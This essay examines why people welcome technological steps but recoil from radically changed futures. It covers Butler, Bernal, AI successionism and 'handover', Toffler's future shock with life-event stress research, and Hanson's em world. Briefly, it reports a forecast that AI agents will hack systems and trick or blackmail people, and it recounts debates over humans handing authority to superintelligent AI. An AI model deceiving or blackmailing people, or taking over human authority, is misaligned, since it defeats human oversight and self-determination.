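# Human attitudes toward radically changed futures and successor AI systems

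## What the question is and how it arose

Many people welcome new technology as it arrives, such as a better phone one year and a new drug the next. But the same people often recoil when given a detailed picture of where such steps might lead, such as a world in which machines do the work and make the decisions, or one in which the leading minds no longer have human bodies. A small group looks forward to such a world.

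The recoil is puzzling because the distant future people picture may be just the sum of the yearly steps. Someone who approves of every step but rejects the total seems to have made a mistake somewhere. Perhaps the total contains a loss too small to notice in any single step. Perhaps the picture alarms people for reasons that have little to do with how good or bad that world would be. Or perhaps people never approved of the steps and only got used to them.

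AI has made the puzzle urgent, but it is older than the computer.

### Butler and Bernal

In June 1863 *The Press*, a daily newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, later known for the satirical novel *Erewhon*. The letter applied the theory of evolution, which Charles Darwin had published less than four years earlier, to clocks and engines. Butler argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern* while animals and plants had hardly changed. He thought human use shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. The pocket watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive such clocks to extinction. Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Machines would surpass people in power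 and self-control, and people would become to them what the horse and the dog are to people. He did not expect machines to kill people off, because they would need humans to build and repair them, at least until they could reproduce by themselves.

Butler then reverses himself and calls for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. He was joking, at least in part (in a footnote, he identifies a rudimentary organ on the bowl of a tobacco pipe). Still, his letter contains the whole puzzle, because he calls the machines "glorious creatures" and thinks people will probably be better off under them, yet says the right response is war to the death.

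The Irish scientist John Desmond Bernal gave a far more detailed picture in 1929, and he supported the future he described. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, the modified human first lives an ordinary life of 60 to 120 years, with plenty of time for dancing and love-making. Surgeons then move the brain, with the eyes and ears still connected, into a short rigid cylinder. An artificial heart and lungs supply it with blood, the eyes look out through periscopes, telescopes and microscopes, and appendages like a crustacean's serve as hands. Later, brains link up and share memories, and synthetic parts gradually replace living brain cells. Bernal granted that the new man would look "strange, monstrous and inhuman" to anyone who had not thought about him before. London's *Daily Herald* covered Bernal's ideas under the headline "NO MORE SEX!", as the historian Patrick McCray recounts in *Worldly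 Devils* (2015).

Bernal wrote that people already hated mechanization and that most would feel far more distaste for even the milder of his proposals. He admitted to feeling it himself while imagining the changes, which suggests that the reaction isn't simply hostility to science. He thought that the faster people's surroundings change, the less their minds can adapt and the more violently they react. The American writer Alvin Toffler later called this kind of strain "future shock". But Bernal also thought that the same changes give more and more power to the people who bring them about. The mechanizers had always won so far, but he expected them to lose if the emotional reaction ever grew faster than their power.

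Bernal's third possible outcome was that humanity would split. Perhaps a tenth of the population, scientists and those who thought like them, would alter their bodies and go their own way, while the rest enjoyed peace and plenty and did not interfere. By the time the majority noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to stop it. Bernal gave his general scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He saw two obstacles to a split, which he expected to weaken with time: science draws its recruits from the whole population, and scientists feel that they belong to it. After a split, the Earth might become a "human zoo", managed so well that the unaltered never noticed their keepers. If there was no room for both groups, the altered would reduce the number of unaltered people.

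Bernal observed in that chapter that the split can be described in two ways, and this remark is central to the later argument. Either the scientists have become a new species and left humanity behind, or humanity, "the humanity that counts", has changed and left behind those too stupid or too stubborn to follow. Both descriptions fit the same events and differ only in whom the speaker means by "we".

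### Who takes over, and what becomes of people

Bernal describes a kind change, a future in which the dominant minds are modified humans, copied human minds or machines. In a role change, people stay what they are but no longer do the work or hold the power they do now. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, gives a clear case in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital, all better than people could, even people assisted by AI. Human involvement only slows the business down, so its owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI systems. If this happens across the world economy, humans lose their primacy in commerce without anyone having attacked them or altered their brains or bodies.

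The categories overlap. Ball raises the possibility that the companies he describes could come to serve the demands of machines more than those of people. The leading minds would then be machines, so the role change would also be a kind change. The distinction is still useful because a person can object to one change and not the other. For example, someone might gladly accept an implant that improved their memory but hate the thought of never being needed again.

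A successor is a being or population that takes over humanity's leading place, whether or not humans survive. The most familiar kind would be human descendants with different values. Bernal doubted that an educated Athenian would have thought the civilization of the 1920s a worthy result of his efforts. He expected people to keep changing as they achieved the future they wanted, and then to want something else. Such descendants need not bring a role change or a kind change, and they seem to frighten people much less than machines do. This may be partly because people mistakenly expect their descendants to share their values. *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers, Moore and Norton, 2017) found that people expect others' preferences and beliefs to shift toward their own over time. Supporters of President Trump, for instance, were more likely to think that future people would share their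 view than that they would oppose it.

Modified humans, such as the ones in Bernal's cylinders, are a second sort of successor. Uploads, a third sort, would be software that reproduces a particular person's mind. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he has signed up with a company for that purpose. The last sort is AI systems, which don't continue any individual's life, though the roboticist Hans Moravec called them humanity's "mind children".

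Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity. The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the label in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), pointing out that many in Silicon Valley reject AI successors but still want "posthumans" to displace the biological species. They insist only that the posthumans be transformed versions of people, ideally of themselves. Torres counts both camps as favoring human extinction. Whether that is fair depends on whether an uploaded person is still one of us, the same question that Bernal's double description raises.

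These futures also differ in whether humans survive. Butler's domesticated humans do, and so do the inhabitants of Bernal's zoo. The version current in late 2026 is called "handover", in which humanity gives an AI control of its future and lives on in comfort, with no say in where its civilization is heading. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), distinguishes this from successionism, a word Teslo reserves for people who would welcome human extinction. Others use it more broadly, for anyone who wants AI to inherit the world even if humans die out as a result. Public statements often don't specify whether humans would survive. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system.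 Musk did not mention whether any people would remain, but Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people.

### What an expression of discomfort may be

Someone who says "I hate the idea of machines running everything" may be predicting harm, expressing a feeling about themselves or their group, or judging that such a world would be worse even if nobody in it came to harm.

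Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, includes all of these in one essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He forecasts that AI agents will be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and that some will pursue their own objectives by tricking or blackmailing people. He reports a feeling in recalling a night in 2023 when he and a colleague sat in the office after an early research result, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. He also makes a value judgment, that society should "enshrine an intrinsic value to being human" in a world where AI could do most tasks.

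The difference between forecasts, feelings and value judgments matters because different things count against each. Evidence can refute a forecast. A feeling may fade with familiarity, which proves little either way. A value judgment can still stand after the forecast that came with it has failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example of such a judgment in a November 2026 post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, in which he denied that he wanted AI to govern. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI, and it would apply even to an AI that governed superbly.

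Bernal thought that there is a "future of desire" and a "future of fate", and that human reason has never learned to separate them.

Social psychologists who study hostility between groups distinguish two sources of it, realistic threats and symbolic threats. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to a group's safety, jobs or resources, as when an illustrator expects to lose commissions to an image generator. A symbolic threat is a perceived danger to a group's identity, values or standing. An illustrator whose income is safe may still feel that being an artist means less now that a machine can make pictures.

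Partiality, unlike feeling threatened, means caring more about some beings because of one's relationship to them rather than their qualities. A mother can pay for her son's schooling, and not for a brighter neighbor's, without believing that her son deserves it more. In the same way, a person can prefer a human future while conceding that machines might be wiser and kinder. Much of the dispute is about whether this preference is decent loyalty or prejudice.

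A debunking argument tries to show that a belief or feeling is poor evidence because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is correct. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson offers one about AI. He suggests that people recoil from AI partly out of prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly out of a fear of change made worse by ignorance. If he is right, their recoil gives little reason to expect a bad outcome. It gives no reason to expect a good one either, since AI could be dangerous even if people fear it for bad reasons.

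### Why the question is now practical

Butler thought the rule of the machines was ages away, but by the autumn of 2026 the people building the most capable AI systems were writing about years and months. Pachocki says machine intelligence is starting to exceed human intelligence "in transformative ways", and he expects the systems of the next few years to drive more and more of their own development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, found that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. According to OpenAI, as reported by Fortune (2026), people still set its research priorities and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. But a dispute has begun over who should be in charge once AI is superintelligent. Axios reported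 on November 25 that some Anthropic employees agree that humans will, and should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic disputed this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, and Amodei called the idea terrible. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, answered that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writings and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad is to not build superintelligent AI at all.

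### The two answers

One answer to the puzzle is that the discomfort comes from a narrow idea of who "we" are. On this view, people identify with the bodies, jobs and customs they happen to have, so they see their descendants as strangers. Hanson is the best-known defender of this answer. Those who accept it would choose the second of Bernal's descriptions, in which humanity has changed rather than ended, and many would extend it to machines. They expect the discomfort to disappear once people have a wider sense of "we", and they do not think anything important will be lost with it.

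The rival answer is that people who feel this discomfort are detecting value loss, the disappearance of something there is good reason to preserve. Teslo warns that even the futures people imagine as good may keep far less of what they love about being human than they expect. On this view, it is not reassuring that later generations would get used to the change, since they might be content only because they no longer knew what was missing.

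A person may hold the first answer about modified humans and the second about AI systems, or divide the cases in some other way. The dispute is also separate from the question of whether AI is dangerous. Hanson and Teslo could agree on the odds of a catastrophe and still disagree about a future in which the machines are kind, everyone is comfortable, and people no longer have much influence over what happens.

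## Future shock: strain from change that comes too fast

When Bernal wrote in 1929 that people react more violently the faster their surroundings change, the idea was nearly a century old. H. B. M. Murphy's *Social Change and Mental Health* traces it to the French psychiatrist Esquirol, who thought that the upheavals of 1830 and 1831 had driven people mad. He blamed fright and political excitement, but also the overturning of so many people's social positions. Forty years later the English psychiatrist Henry Maudsley used similar reasoning to explain why madness was supposedly rare among "primitive" peoples, who he thought were too conservative to become dangerously excited.

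If change that comes too fast is itself a source of strain, that offers a simple explanation for why people might welcome each step but recoil from the total. Someone could approve of every step, have no objection to the world that results, and still suffer because the steps came too close together.

### Toffler's mechanism

Alvin Toffler coined the phrase "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article, for the "shattering stress and disorientation" that people suffer when they go through too much change in too short a time. *Future Shock*, the 1970 bestseller he wrote with his wife Heidi, gave the idea its modern form. He thought future shock was a real sickness and that growing numbers of people already had it.

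Toffler modeled the term "future shock" on culture shock, which travelers feel in a country where yes may mean no, a "fixed price" is negotiable and laughter may signal anger. The cues they relied on at home no longer work, so they become bewildered and judge badly. In future shock, people stay where they are while a new culture forms on top of the old one. Toffler considered this much more serious, since a traveler can always go home.

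Future shock begins when change accelerates. People's ties to things, places, friends, employers and ideas grow shorter, which Toffler called transience, and their expectations of how long a job or a friendship should last go out of date. They also meet more novelty, meaning situations their habits haven't prepared them for. Toffler's examples included transplanted organs, bodies designed before birth and cyborgs, so change in kind was part of his subject from the start. People's choices also multiply until choosing becomes a burden, which he called "overchoice".

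All this strains what Toffler called the adaptive range, the band of stimulation within which a person copes well. Both too little and too much stimulation are bad for people. Within the range, they can handle most of the day by routine, with little effort. Novelty forces them to think decisions through from the beginning, transience gives them less time to decide and makes each decision useful for less time, and overchoice gives them more options to consider. Above the range, people misread what is happening around them, make erratic decisions and eventually fall ill.

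Toffler's most distinctive claim was that the rate of change matters separately from its direction, and sometimes matters more. He complained that most research looked only at the direction of change and ignored its speed. On his account, change that came too fast could harm people even if they all wanted the result.

Toffler described four ways overloaded people try and fail to cope. Some deny that anything basic has changed. Others specialize, like a physician who adopts every advance in medicine but rejects change in politics or family life, and who may one day find the specialty itself obsolete. Reversionists go back to habits that used to work and cling to them harder as those habits work less well. Toffler found reversionists on the political left as well as the right. Super-simplifiers seize on a single idea that seems to explain everything.

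People like this certainly exist, but the list makes it too easy to dismiss objections. Under it, a person who thinks some older arrangement was better counts as a reversionist, and their objection counts as a symptom, even though the older arrangement may have been better.

Toffler wanted people to manage change rather than stop it. He thought that nobody could suppress it, and that turning against technology would be wrong while so much of the world was poor. Individuals could protect "stability zones", for instance by keeping the same home and friends through a change of career. Communities could set up "enclaves of the past" where life moved more slowly, and governments could screen new technologies for their social effects before releasing them.

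Toffler acknowledged that science lacked even an adequate theory of adaptation. He offered the adaptive range as a first approximation, like a medieval map full of mistakes but still useful to explorers.

### Adding up a year of changes

To support his claim that too much change makes people ill, Toffler used a new measure of change, the Social Readjustment Rating Scale, which the Seattle psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published in 1967. They asked 394 people how much readjustment various events would require, whether or not the events were welcome. They gave marriage an arbitrary value of 500, and people rated the other events against it. Holmes and Rahe averaged the answers and divided by ten, which gave 100 points for the death of a spouse, 50 for marriage and 12 for Christmas. A person's score is the total for all the listed events they went through in a set period, often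 a year.

Take a translator whose employer replaces her with software. She loses her job (47 points), her finances change (38), she goes into a different line of work (36) and she moves to a cheaper town (20). Her total is 141, just under 150, the conventional boundary between a slight and a moderate risk of illness. Suppose now that the same four things had happened to her at a rate of one a year. She would have ended up in the same town with the same new job, but no single year would have scored above 47. That is why the scale suited Toffler so well. It measures how tightly changes crowd together and ignores where they lead. (It also ignores what losing an occupation does to someone's sense of who they are.)

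The weights are more than half a century old. In 2023 Wallace, Cooper and colleagues published new ones in *The social readjustment rating scale*, based on ratings by 540 adults, most of them British. Only four weights fell, and the new weights raise the translator's score by more than a third.

| Event | 1967 weight | 2023 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | 47 | 61 |
| Change in finances | 38 | 52 |
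| Different line of work | 36 | 39 |
| Change of residence | 20 | 43 |
| Total | 141 | 195 |

The translator's score of 195 doesn't mean her year is more dangerous than it was before, because the 150 threshold belongs to the old weights. The highest possible score rose from 1,466 to 1,871. If the threshold rises in the same proportion, to about 191, she moves from just below it to just above it. Nothing in her life has changed, so crossing the threshold can't mean very much.

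The higher weights are poor evidence that people now find change harder to bear, because the new raters lived in a different country, worked from different instructions, and answered between February and May 2021, during the pandemic. They also ranked the events in much the same order as the Americans of the 1960s had. Wallace and colleagues measured the agreement at 0.75, where 1 would be an identical ranking. The exception was financial events, for which they found no statistically significant relation between the old and new weights. The weight for foreclosure, for example, rose from 30 to 62.

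### How well the scores predict illness

A study of adult Polish men, *How Stress Is Related to Age, Education, Physical Activity, Body Mass Index*, repeats the odds usually quoted with the scale. A score of 150 to 199 is linked to a 37 percent chance of serious illness within two years, 200 to 299 to a 51 percent chance, and above 300 to a 79 percent chance. These odds would justify every doctor using the questionnaire if they held generally.

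The US Navy's results were much weaker. In a study published in 1970, Rahe and two coauthors asked about 2,500 sailors which events they had gone through in the previous six months, then followed their health records for the next six. The correlation between score and illness was 0.118, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Life Change and Illness Studies* (Rahe and Arthur, 1978) reports this correlation, rounded to 0.12, as a result of the Navy research, though popular accounts sometimes attribute it to Holmes and Rahe's 1967 work and say it came from the files of medical patients.

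Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. The square of 0.118 is about 0.014, so the sailors' scores accounted for about 1.4 percent of the variation in how much illness they reported. If 200 men were split evenly into high and low scorers and 100 of them fell ill, about 56 of the sick men would come from the high-scoring half and 44 from the low-scoring half. That difference might matter to a navy planning its hospital beds, but it would be little help in predicting whether a particular sailor would fall ill.

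The Navy data may understate the strain Toffler described, because they counted illnesses that men had reported to medical staff, and many people who feel terrible never see a doctor. Rahe and Arthur looked separately at the stages between life change and reported illness. They found a correlation of about 0.30 between recent life changes and the bodily symptoms men noticed, and about 0.24 between those symptoms and later illness reports. The 0.30 correlation is closer to Toffler's subject, since he was writing about disorientation and distress, and it corresponds to 9 percent of the variation in symptoms.

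But the men reported their symptoms and their recent changes at the same point in the study, and someone who feels unwell may remember more upheaval. Johnson and Sarason (1978), in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*, cite a critic who found that as many as 29 of the 42 items on an early version of the questionnaire could be symptoms or consequences of illness, such as changes in sleep or trouble with the boss. Researchers who counted only events outside people's control still found a link between change and illness, so this overlap can't fully explain it. Asking about the changes first and the illnesses later, as the Navy did, doesn't settle the question either, because a third factor, such as poverty, might cause both upheaval and worse health.

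People also varied widely around these averages, because strain depended on more than the amount of change. In the early Seattle studies, about 30 percent of those with very high scores stayed well for the following year. Rahe and Arthur thought that friends, earlier experience and a person's view of the event all made a difference. In Navy training, uric acid in the men's blood rose when they saw the demands as frightening but manageable. When they saw similar training as a burden and thought they would probably fail, their uric acid fell and their cholesterol rose.

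### Pace or direction

A more serious question for Toffler's theory is whether good changes do any harm. He claims that the speed of change matters apart from its direction, which implies that a promotion, a wedding and a move to a better house should wear a person down much as misfortunes requiring equal readjustment would. The scale relies on the same assumption, since it adds welcome and unwelcome events together.

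Johnson and Sarason describe research by Vinokur and Selzer, who scored the good and bad changes in people's lives separately and compared both with depression, anxiety, aggression, paranoia and suicidal tendencies. Only the bad changes were significantly related to any of these. Another team found much the same. If this is right, the strain that seems to come from change comes mostly from misfortune, and fast-changing times are hard on people when they bring a lot of it.

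Rahe and Arthur answered that bad events may do more damage only because they usually force a bigger readjustment, as a death does compared with a vacation. They also found that the sailors they studied could not agree on which events were good. A later study by Scully and coauthors, described by Wallace and colleagues, gives them some support. In that study, the full list of events accounted for more of people's stress symptoms than the undesirable events alone. The sociologist Robert Lauer, who tested Toffler's thesis in the journal *Social Forces* in 1974, was among the researchers who had already found that total life change scores correlate with anxiety. But that correlation doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of misfortune either.

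There is good evidence that upheaval is stressful, but much weaker evidence that its speed does harm when the changes are welcome. This matters for attitudes to AI because a slower transition would remove most of the distress if speed were the main cause. If the distress comes from losses, slowing down would help only to the extent that it gave people time to prevent them or make up for them.

### McCarthy's reply

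Another gap in the evidence on life events is that it concerns changes in individual lives, such as marriage, moving house and the death of a relative, which were common long before computers. Toffler's conclusion requires the further assumption that faster technological progress brings more change to ordinary lives.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", denied this. In a short essay also called *Future Shock* (1971), he distinguished the pace of technology from the rate of change in how people live. Nuclear power was a great technical advance, but when he pressed a light switch, it made no difference to him whether the electricity came from uranium or coal.

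By that standard, the big changes had come earlier. Between 1890 and 1930, electric light, central heating, the telephone, the car, movies and radio all came into common use. Middle-class families learned to live without servants and moved to the suburbs, and young people with cars courted differently. McCarthy thought technology had changed daily life only slowly in the 30 years before 1971. Television extended what radio had begun, and mass air travel had less social effect than mass rail travel had almost a century before.

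McCarthy attributed much of the stress people were under to the rapid social, political and ideological change of the previous five years. He said that part of it came from people blaming technology for what was really social change, and that this mistake led them to the wrong remedy, slowing down technology, when they needed to adapt to the social changes.

He returned to the argument in *We Have Fewer Inventions to Get Used To* (1986), where he judged that indoor toilets had had more social impact than the laser. This time he explained why he was leaving out prosperity and medical progress. People find prosperity easy to get used to, and they regard health as normal. His mother had thought it a great success that both her sons survived childhood, while he took the survival of his own children for granted.

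That recollection weakens Toffler's argument more than McCarthy seems to have noticed. The death of a close family member carries 63 points on the Holmes and Rahe scale, more than losing a job. A family of his grandparents' generation that lost a child scored those points regardless of the technology it had. As such deaths became rare, many people were spared one of the heaviest items on the scale, during the same decades when technology was supposedly overwhelming them. So by his own preferred measure, Toffler could not assume that modern people had more to adjust to than their grandparents.

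McCarthy's case also has weaknesses. He counted inventions and judged their effects informally, without measuring strain. He treated social and technological change as competing explanations, although his own example of the car and courtship shows technology causing social change. Toffler had written about marriages, friendships and employers as well as machines. In 1971 McCarthy also wrongly expected technology to be changing daily life rapidly again within five to ten years. By his own account it still wasn't doing so in 1986, when he said only that such a period might return.

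If McCarthy was right about 1890 to 1930, Toffler's theory predicts that people of that time should have suffered badly from future shock. Bernal's remark in 1929 that people already hated mechanization fits the prediction. But Esquirol made a similar diagnosis a century earlier, before any of the inventions McCarthy cited. Such complaints turn up in every period, so Bernal's remark is weak evidence about his own.

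McCarthy's distinction still applies to the speed-up in AI research that Amodei described in 2026. A model that doubles its score on a mathematics test changes nothing at home for most people. Future shock becomes a plausible explanation for someone's distress once AI has changed their job, their child's school or how they deal with their bank, and then changes it again before they have adjusted.

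### When fast change becomes a rupture

In *Toward a Psychology of Social Change* (2017), the psychologist de la Sablonnière offers a way to tell when change will be hard on a whole population. She screened more than 5,000 abstracts from psychology and sociology and built a typology from 325 articles. She looks at how fast an event is and how it affects a society's structure, its norms and its members' sense of cultural identity.

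In what she calls stability, an event leaves all of these in balance, even if it happens quickly or hits a few individuals hard. In incremental social change, a slow event gradually transforms the society. Dramatic social change requires four things together: a rapid pace, a rupture in the social structure, a rupture in the norms and a threat to cultural identity. Her remaining category, inertia, covers a society already out of balance, where new events neither restore order nor give people a clearer sense of who they are. She warns that an observer could confuse inertia with dramatic change. People living in inertia may have less hope than people in a revolution, which at least offers the prospect of something better.

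Her example of dramatic change is Zoia, a Russian engineer whom the Soviet authorities had sent to Central Asia as a young woman. The Soviet Union collapsed when Zoia was in her fifties. She lost her life savings, many of her neighbors now disapproved of her speaking Russian, and although she was a chief engineer, she had to sell newspapers on a street corner to pay for necessities. The Holmes and Rahe scale would count the change in her finances and the second job, but not the loss of her country or the lower standing of Russians in the republic that replaced it.

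For de la Sablonnière, then, speed is only one ingredient of dramatic change. This corrects Toffler in two ways. Her typology counts a rush of new gadgets as stability if it leaves institutions and identities alone, and a slow event may remake a society completely without a dramatic rupture. Ball imagines companies handing their decisions to AI systems. Over five years, that might be a collapse of the kind that Zoia lived through. Over 60 years, it could count as incremental, with each generation getting used to its own small part of the change, but humans would still have lost their economic primacy.

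### Changes people live through and futures they imagine

Future shock can explain some of the hostility to AI. For example, a teacher who has rewritten her courses three times in two years because of new software may now loathe every announcement of another model, even if she liked each version when it arrived. Her strain comes from the accumulated changes, and she might welcome the same tools if they came ten years apart.

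Future shock does much less to explain why someone recoils when reading about Bernal's brains in cylinders. The next morning the reader takes the same bus to the same office, and their habits still work, so they have nothing to adapt to. Rahe and Arthur note that life change scores do not generally indicate anticipated stress, so even a perfect correlation between those scores and illness would not explain this reader's reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's later "shock levels", which rank future technologies by how much they startle people, concern reactions to ideas and share little with Toffler's sickness except the word "shock".

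Anticipating change can also be a strain. A translator who expects to lose her job next spring may sleep badly all winter. But she is reacting to a forecast about her own life, and a better forecast would help her. Someone who dislikes the thought of machines running the world in 2300 is not worrying about disruption to their own life.

Strain in the present may also make people more hostile to futures they only imagine. A tired and disoriented person, for example, may have less patience for talk of posthumans. Bernal seems to have thought something similar, since he discussed distaste for mechanization together with distaste for his own proposals. Asking the same people about distant futures in calm and turbulent years would help test this, but the research on life events doesn't do that.

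Toffler's distinction between the rate and direction of change can help you work out why you dislike a possible future. One test is to ask whether you would still object if it arrived over 500 years, so gradually that nobody had to change jobs, habits or beliefs in a hurry. If not, you were objecting to the pace. If you would still hate to see humanity end up there, future shock doesn't explain your objection, and slowing the change won't resolve it.

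## How people judge futures they can only imagine

Robin Hanson has spent four decades among futurists and their audiences. In 2023 he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future but quickly lose that optimism and become deeply uncomfortable when someone shows them a distant future in plausible detail. He thinks they usually escape this discomfort by believing that what they were shown is science fiction and can't really happen.

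If Hanson is right, people can approve of progress and recoil from its results because the idea of progress has no details to dislike. Their discomfort should also rise whenever a strange future becomes easier to believe in. In 2023, he thought ChatGPT was making such a future more believable and frightening people into supporting regulation. His historical example was nuclear energy, which he says the public rejected about fifty years ago after picturing a nuclear future unusually vividly.

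Hanson offered no data for any of this, but he had already tried something like the experiment on his own readers.

### A world of copied minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a world run by uploads, or "ems" (short for emulations). He assumes that within a century or so engineers will be able to scan a human brain and simulate it cell by cell, before anyone builds a comparable AI from scratch. He then uses present-day economics and social science to work out what would follow, down to how ems would cool their buildings and what swear words they might use.

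Most of this scenario follows from how easily software can be copied. A company that needs a thousand programmers can find one brilliant programmer and run a thousand copies of her. Skilled labor becomes almost unlimited, so wages fall to the cost of renting the hardware an em runs on. Most of the world's trillions of ems are copies of a few exceptionally productive people. Some are "spurs", copies that do one short task and then end or retire. *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes how an employer might use such copies. One em takes a vacation every day. Each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation, even though 99.9 percent of the company's ems are working at any moment.

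In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, ems (computer emulations of human brains) never go hungry or get sick, and their virtual surroundings are pleasant. They can run a thousand times faster than a human brain. The world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, might double every month or even every day. Biological humans are far too slow to compete for jobs. Those who own part of the em economy could stay rich, while the rest are "likely to starve" (quoted in Baum, 2017, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*). The whole era lasts only a calendar year or two, which is thousands of years to a fast em, and Hanson says little about what comes next.

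In Hanson's em world, copied minds run society, which changes both the kind of beings in charge and the role of everyone who keeps a body. Hanson doesn't consider this world a dystopia. He accepts that readers who want to prevent it may be staying true to their values, but he asks them to consider first what ems would enjoy, what they would be proud of and how they would criticize our time.

### How readers reacted

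In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson went through the early reviews of his book and found more admiration and disbelief than horror. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* called the book "alluring" but noted that not everyone would accept that ems (brain emulations) were possible. The physicist Richard Jones thought mind uploading would not be possible any time soon, and he criticized almost everything in the book except the physics. Hanson's view that disbelief keeps people calm fits the doubters but not the admirers, though people who review books about simulated brains are probably harder to disturb than most.

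Some of the objections were forecasts. Baum, who studies global catastrophes, expected ems to be clever enough to trick or threaten even rich humans out of their property, so that people would die out or barely survive in poverty. In *The Age of Em*, a Bet On It blog post named after the book, the economist Bryan Caplan calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance over a single human year would be around 40 percent, because so many em generations would fit into it.

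Caplan also thought Hanson's attempts to calm his readers backfired. Hanson had pointed out that nearly every animal, and nearly every human until a few hundred years ago, lived at subsistence level. Caplan replied that no middle-class parent would feel better on hearing this about their child's future. He doubted that ems would be conscious. In the comments on Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016), Hanson told Caplan that his horror made sense only to someone who thought moral value depended on which atoms a creature was made of.

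Alexander liked the book very much but disapproved of the world it describes. He expected employers to modify ems, removing their sexual desire and giving them the equivalent of powerful stimulants, until they could think only about the task in front of them. He noted that *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment. He conceded that our ancestors would be just as horrified by us, and that it is hard to argue on utilitarian grounds against a world of happy workers. But he asked whether people may defend their values to the end while knowing that those values are provincial and arbitrary. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that breaks, wandering thoughts and love all help people work well, so competition would tend to preserve them. He added that employers in an em economy would want to copy people like Alexander, who wrote long essays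 while holding a full-time job.

Audiences at Hanson's talks came closest to the reaction he describes. Many complained that humans would no longer be at the center of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while. This suggests that some people object to a change in their role even when it would make them rich. Caplan thought the complaint was silly, since nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars themselves.

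This is weak evidence that detail itself causes alarm. *The Age of Em* is more detailed than most pictures of the future, but it also describes subsistence wages, mass deletion and a good chance of starvation for people without investments. Alexander objected to particular things in it. A reader who learns about those things and turns against the em world may simply be better informed. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could take an attractive future and a grim one, and give some people a one-line summary of each and others a full chapter. If detail alarms people whatever it contains, the attractive future should also lose support when described at length.

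Disbelief may also be more reasonable than Hanson suggests. In *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, on his site aleph.se, the computational neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg notes that each added detail can make a scenario more compelling while making it less likely. If a scenario has ten independent features, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent. Hanson put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, though he expected it to be a useful guide to many similar ones.

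### Does distance make people think vaguely?

Sandberg thought that Hanson's detail pushed readers out of "far mode", in which the future is a neat utopia or dystopia, and into "near mode", in which it seems to demand a response. He compared this to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. On this theory, people think more abstractly about things further away in time or space, less likely to happen, or connected with people unlike themselves. A year before a friend's wedding, you might think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

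The theory can explain Hanson's observation only if distance makes people think abstractly and abstract thinking makes them comfortable. The first of these claims is central to the theory, and for years it seemed well supported.

In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". People imagining next year chose the abstract description more often. The difference was large (0.92 standard deviations). A randomly chosen person from the next-year group would give more abstract answers than one from the tomorrow group about 74 percent of the time.

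Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a project with 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants. They found a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, which lowers that 74 percent to about 52, where 50 would be chance. On average, people imagining next year chose only a third of one extra abstract description out of 19. Changing an event's physical distance or likelihood made no clear difference. Social distance seemed to make people think more concretely, the opposite of the prediction, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions tending to sound nicer.

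*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), an earlier paper by another team, reported equally bad results. It repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with 6,513 participants, and 19 failed to replicate.

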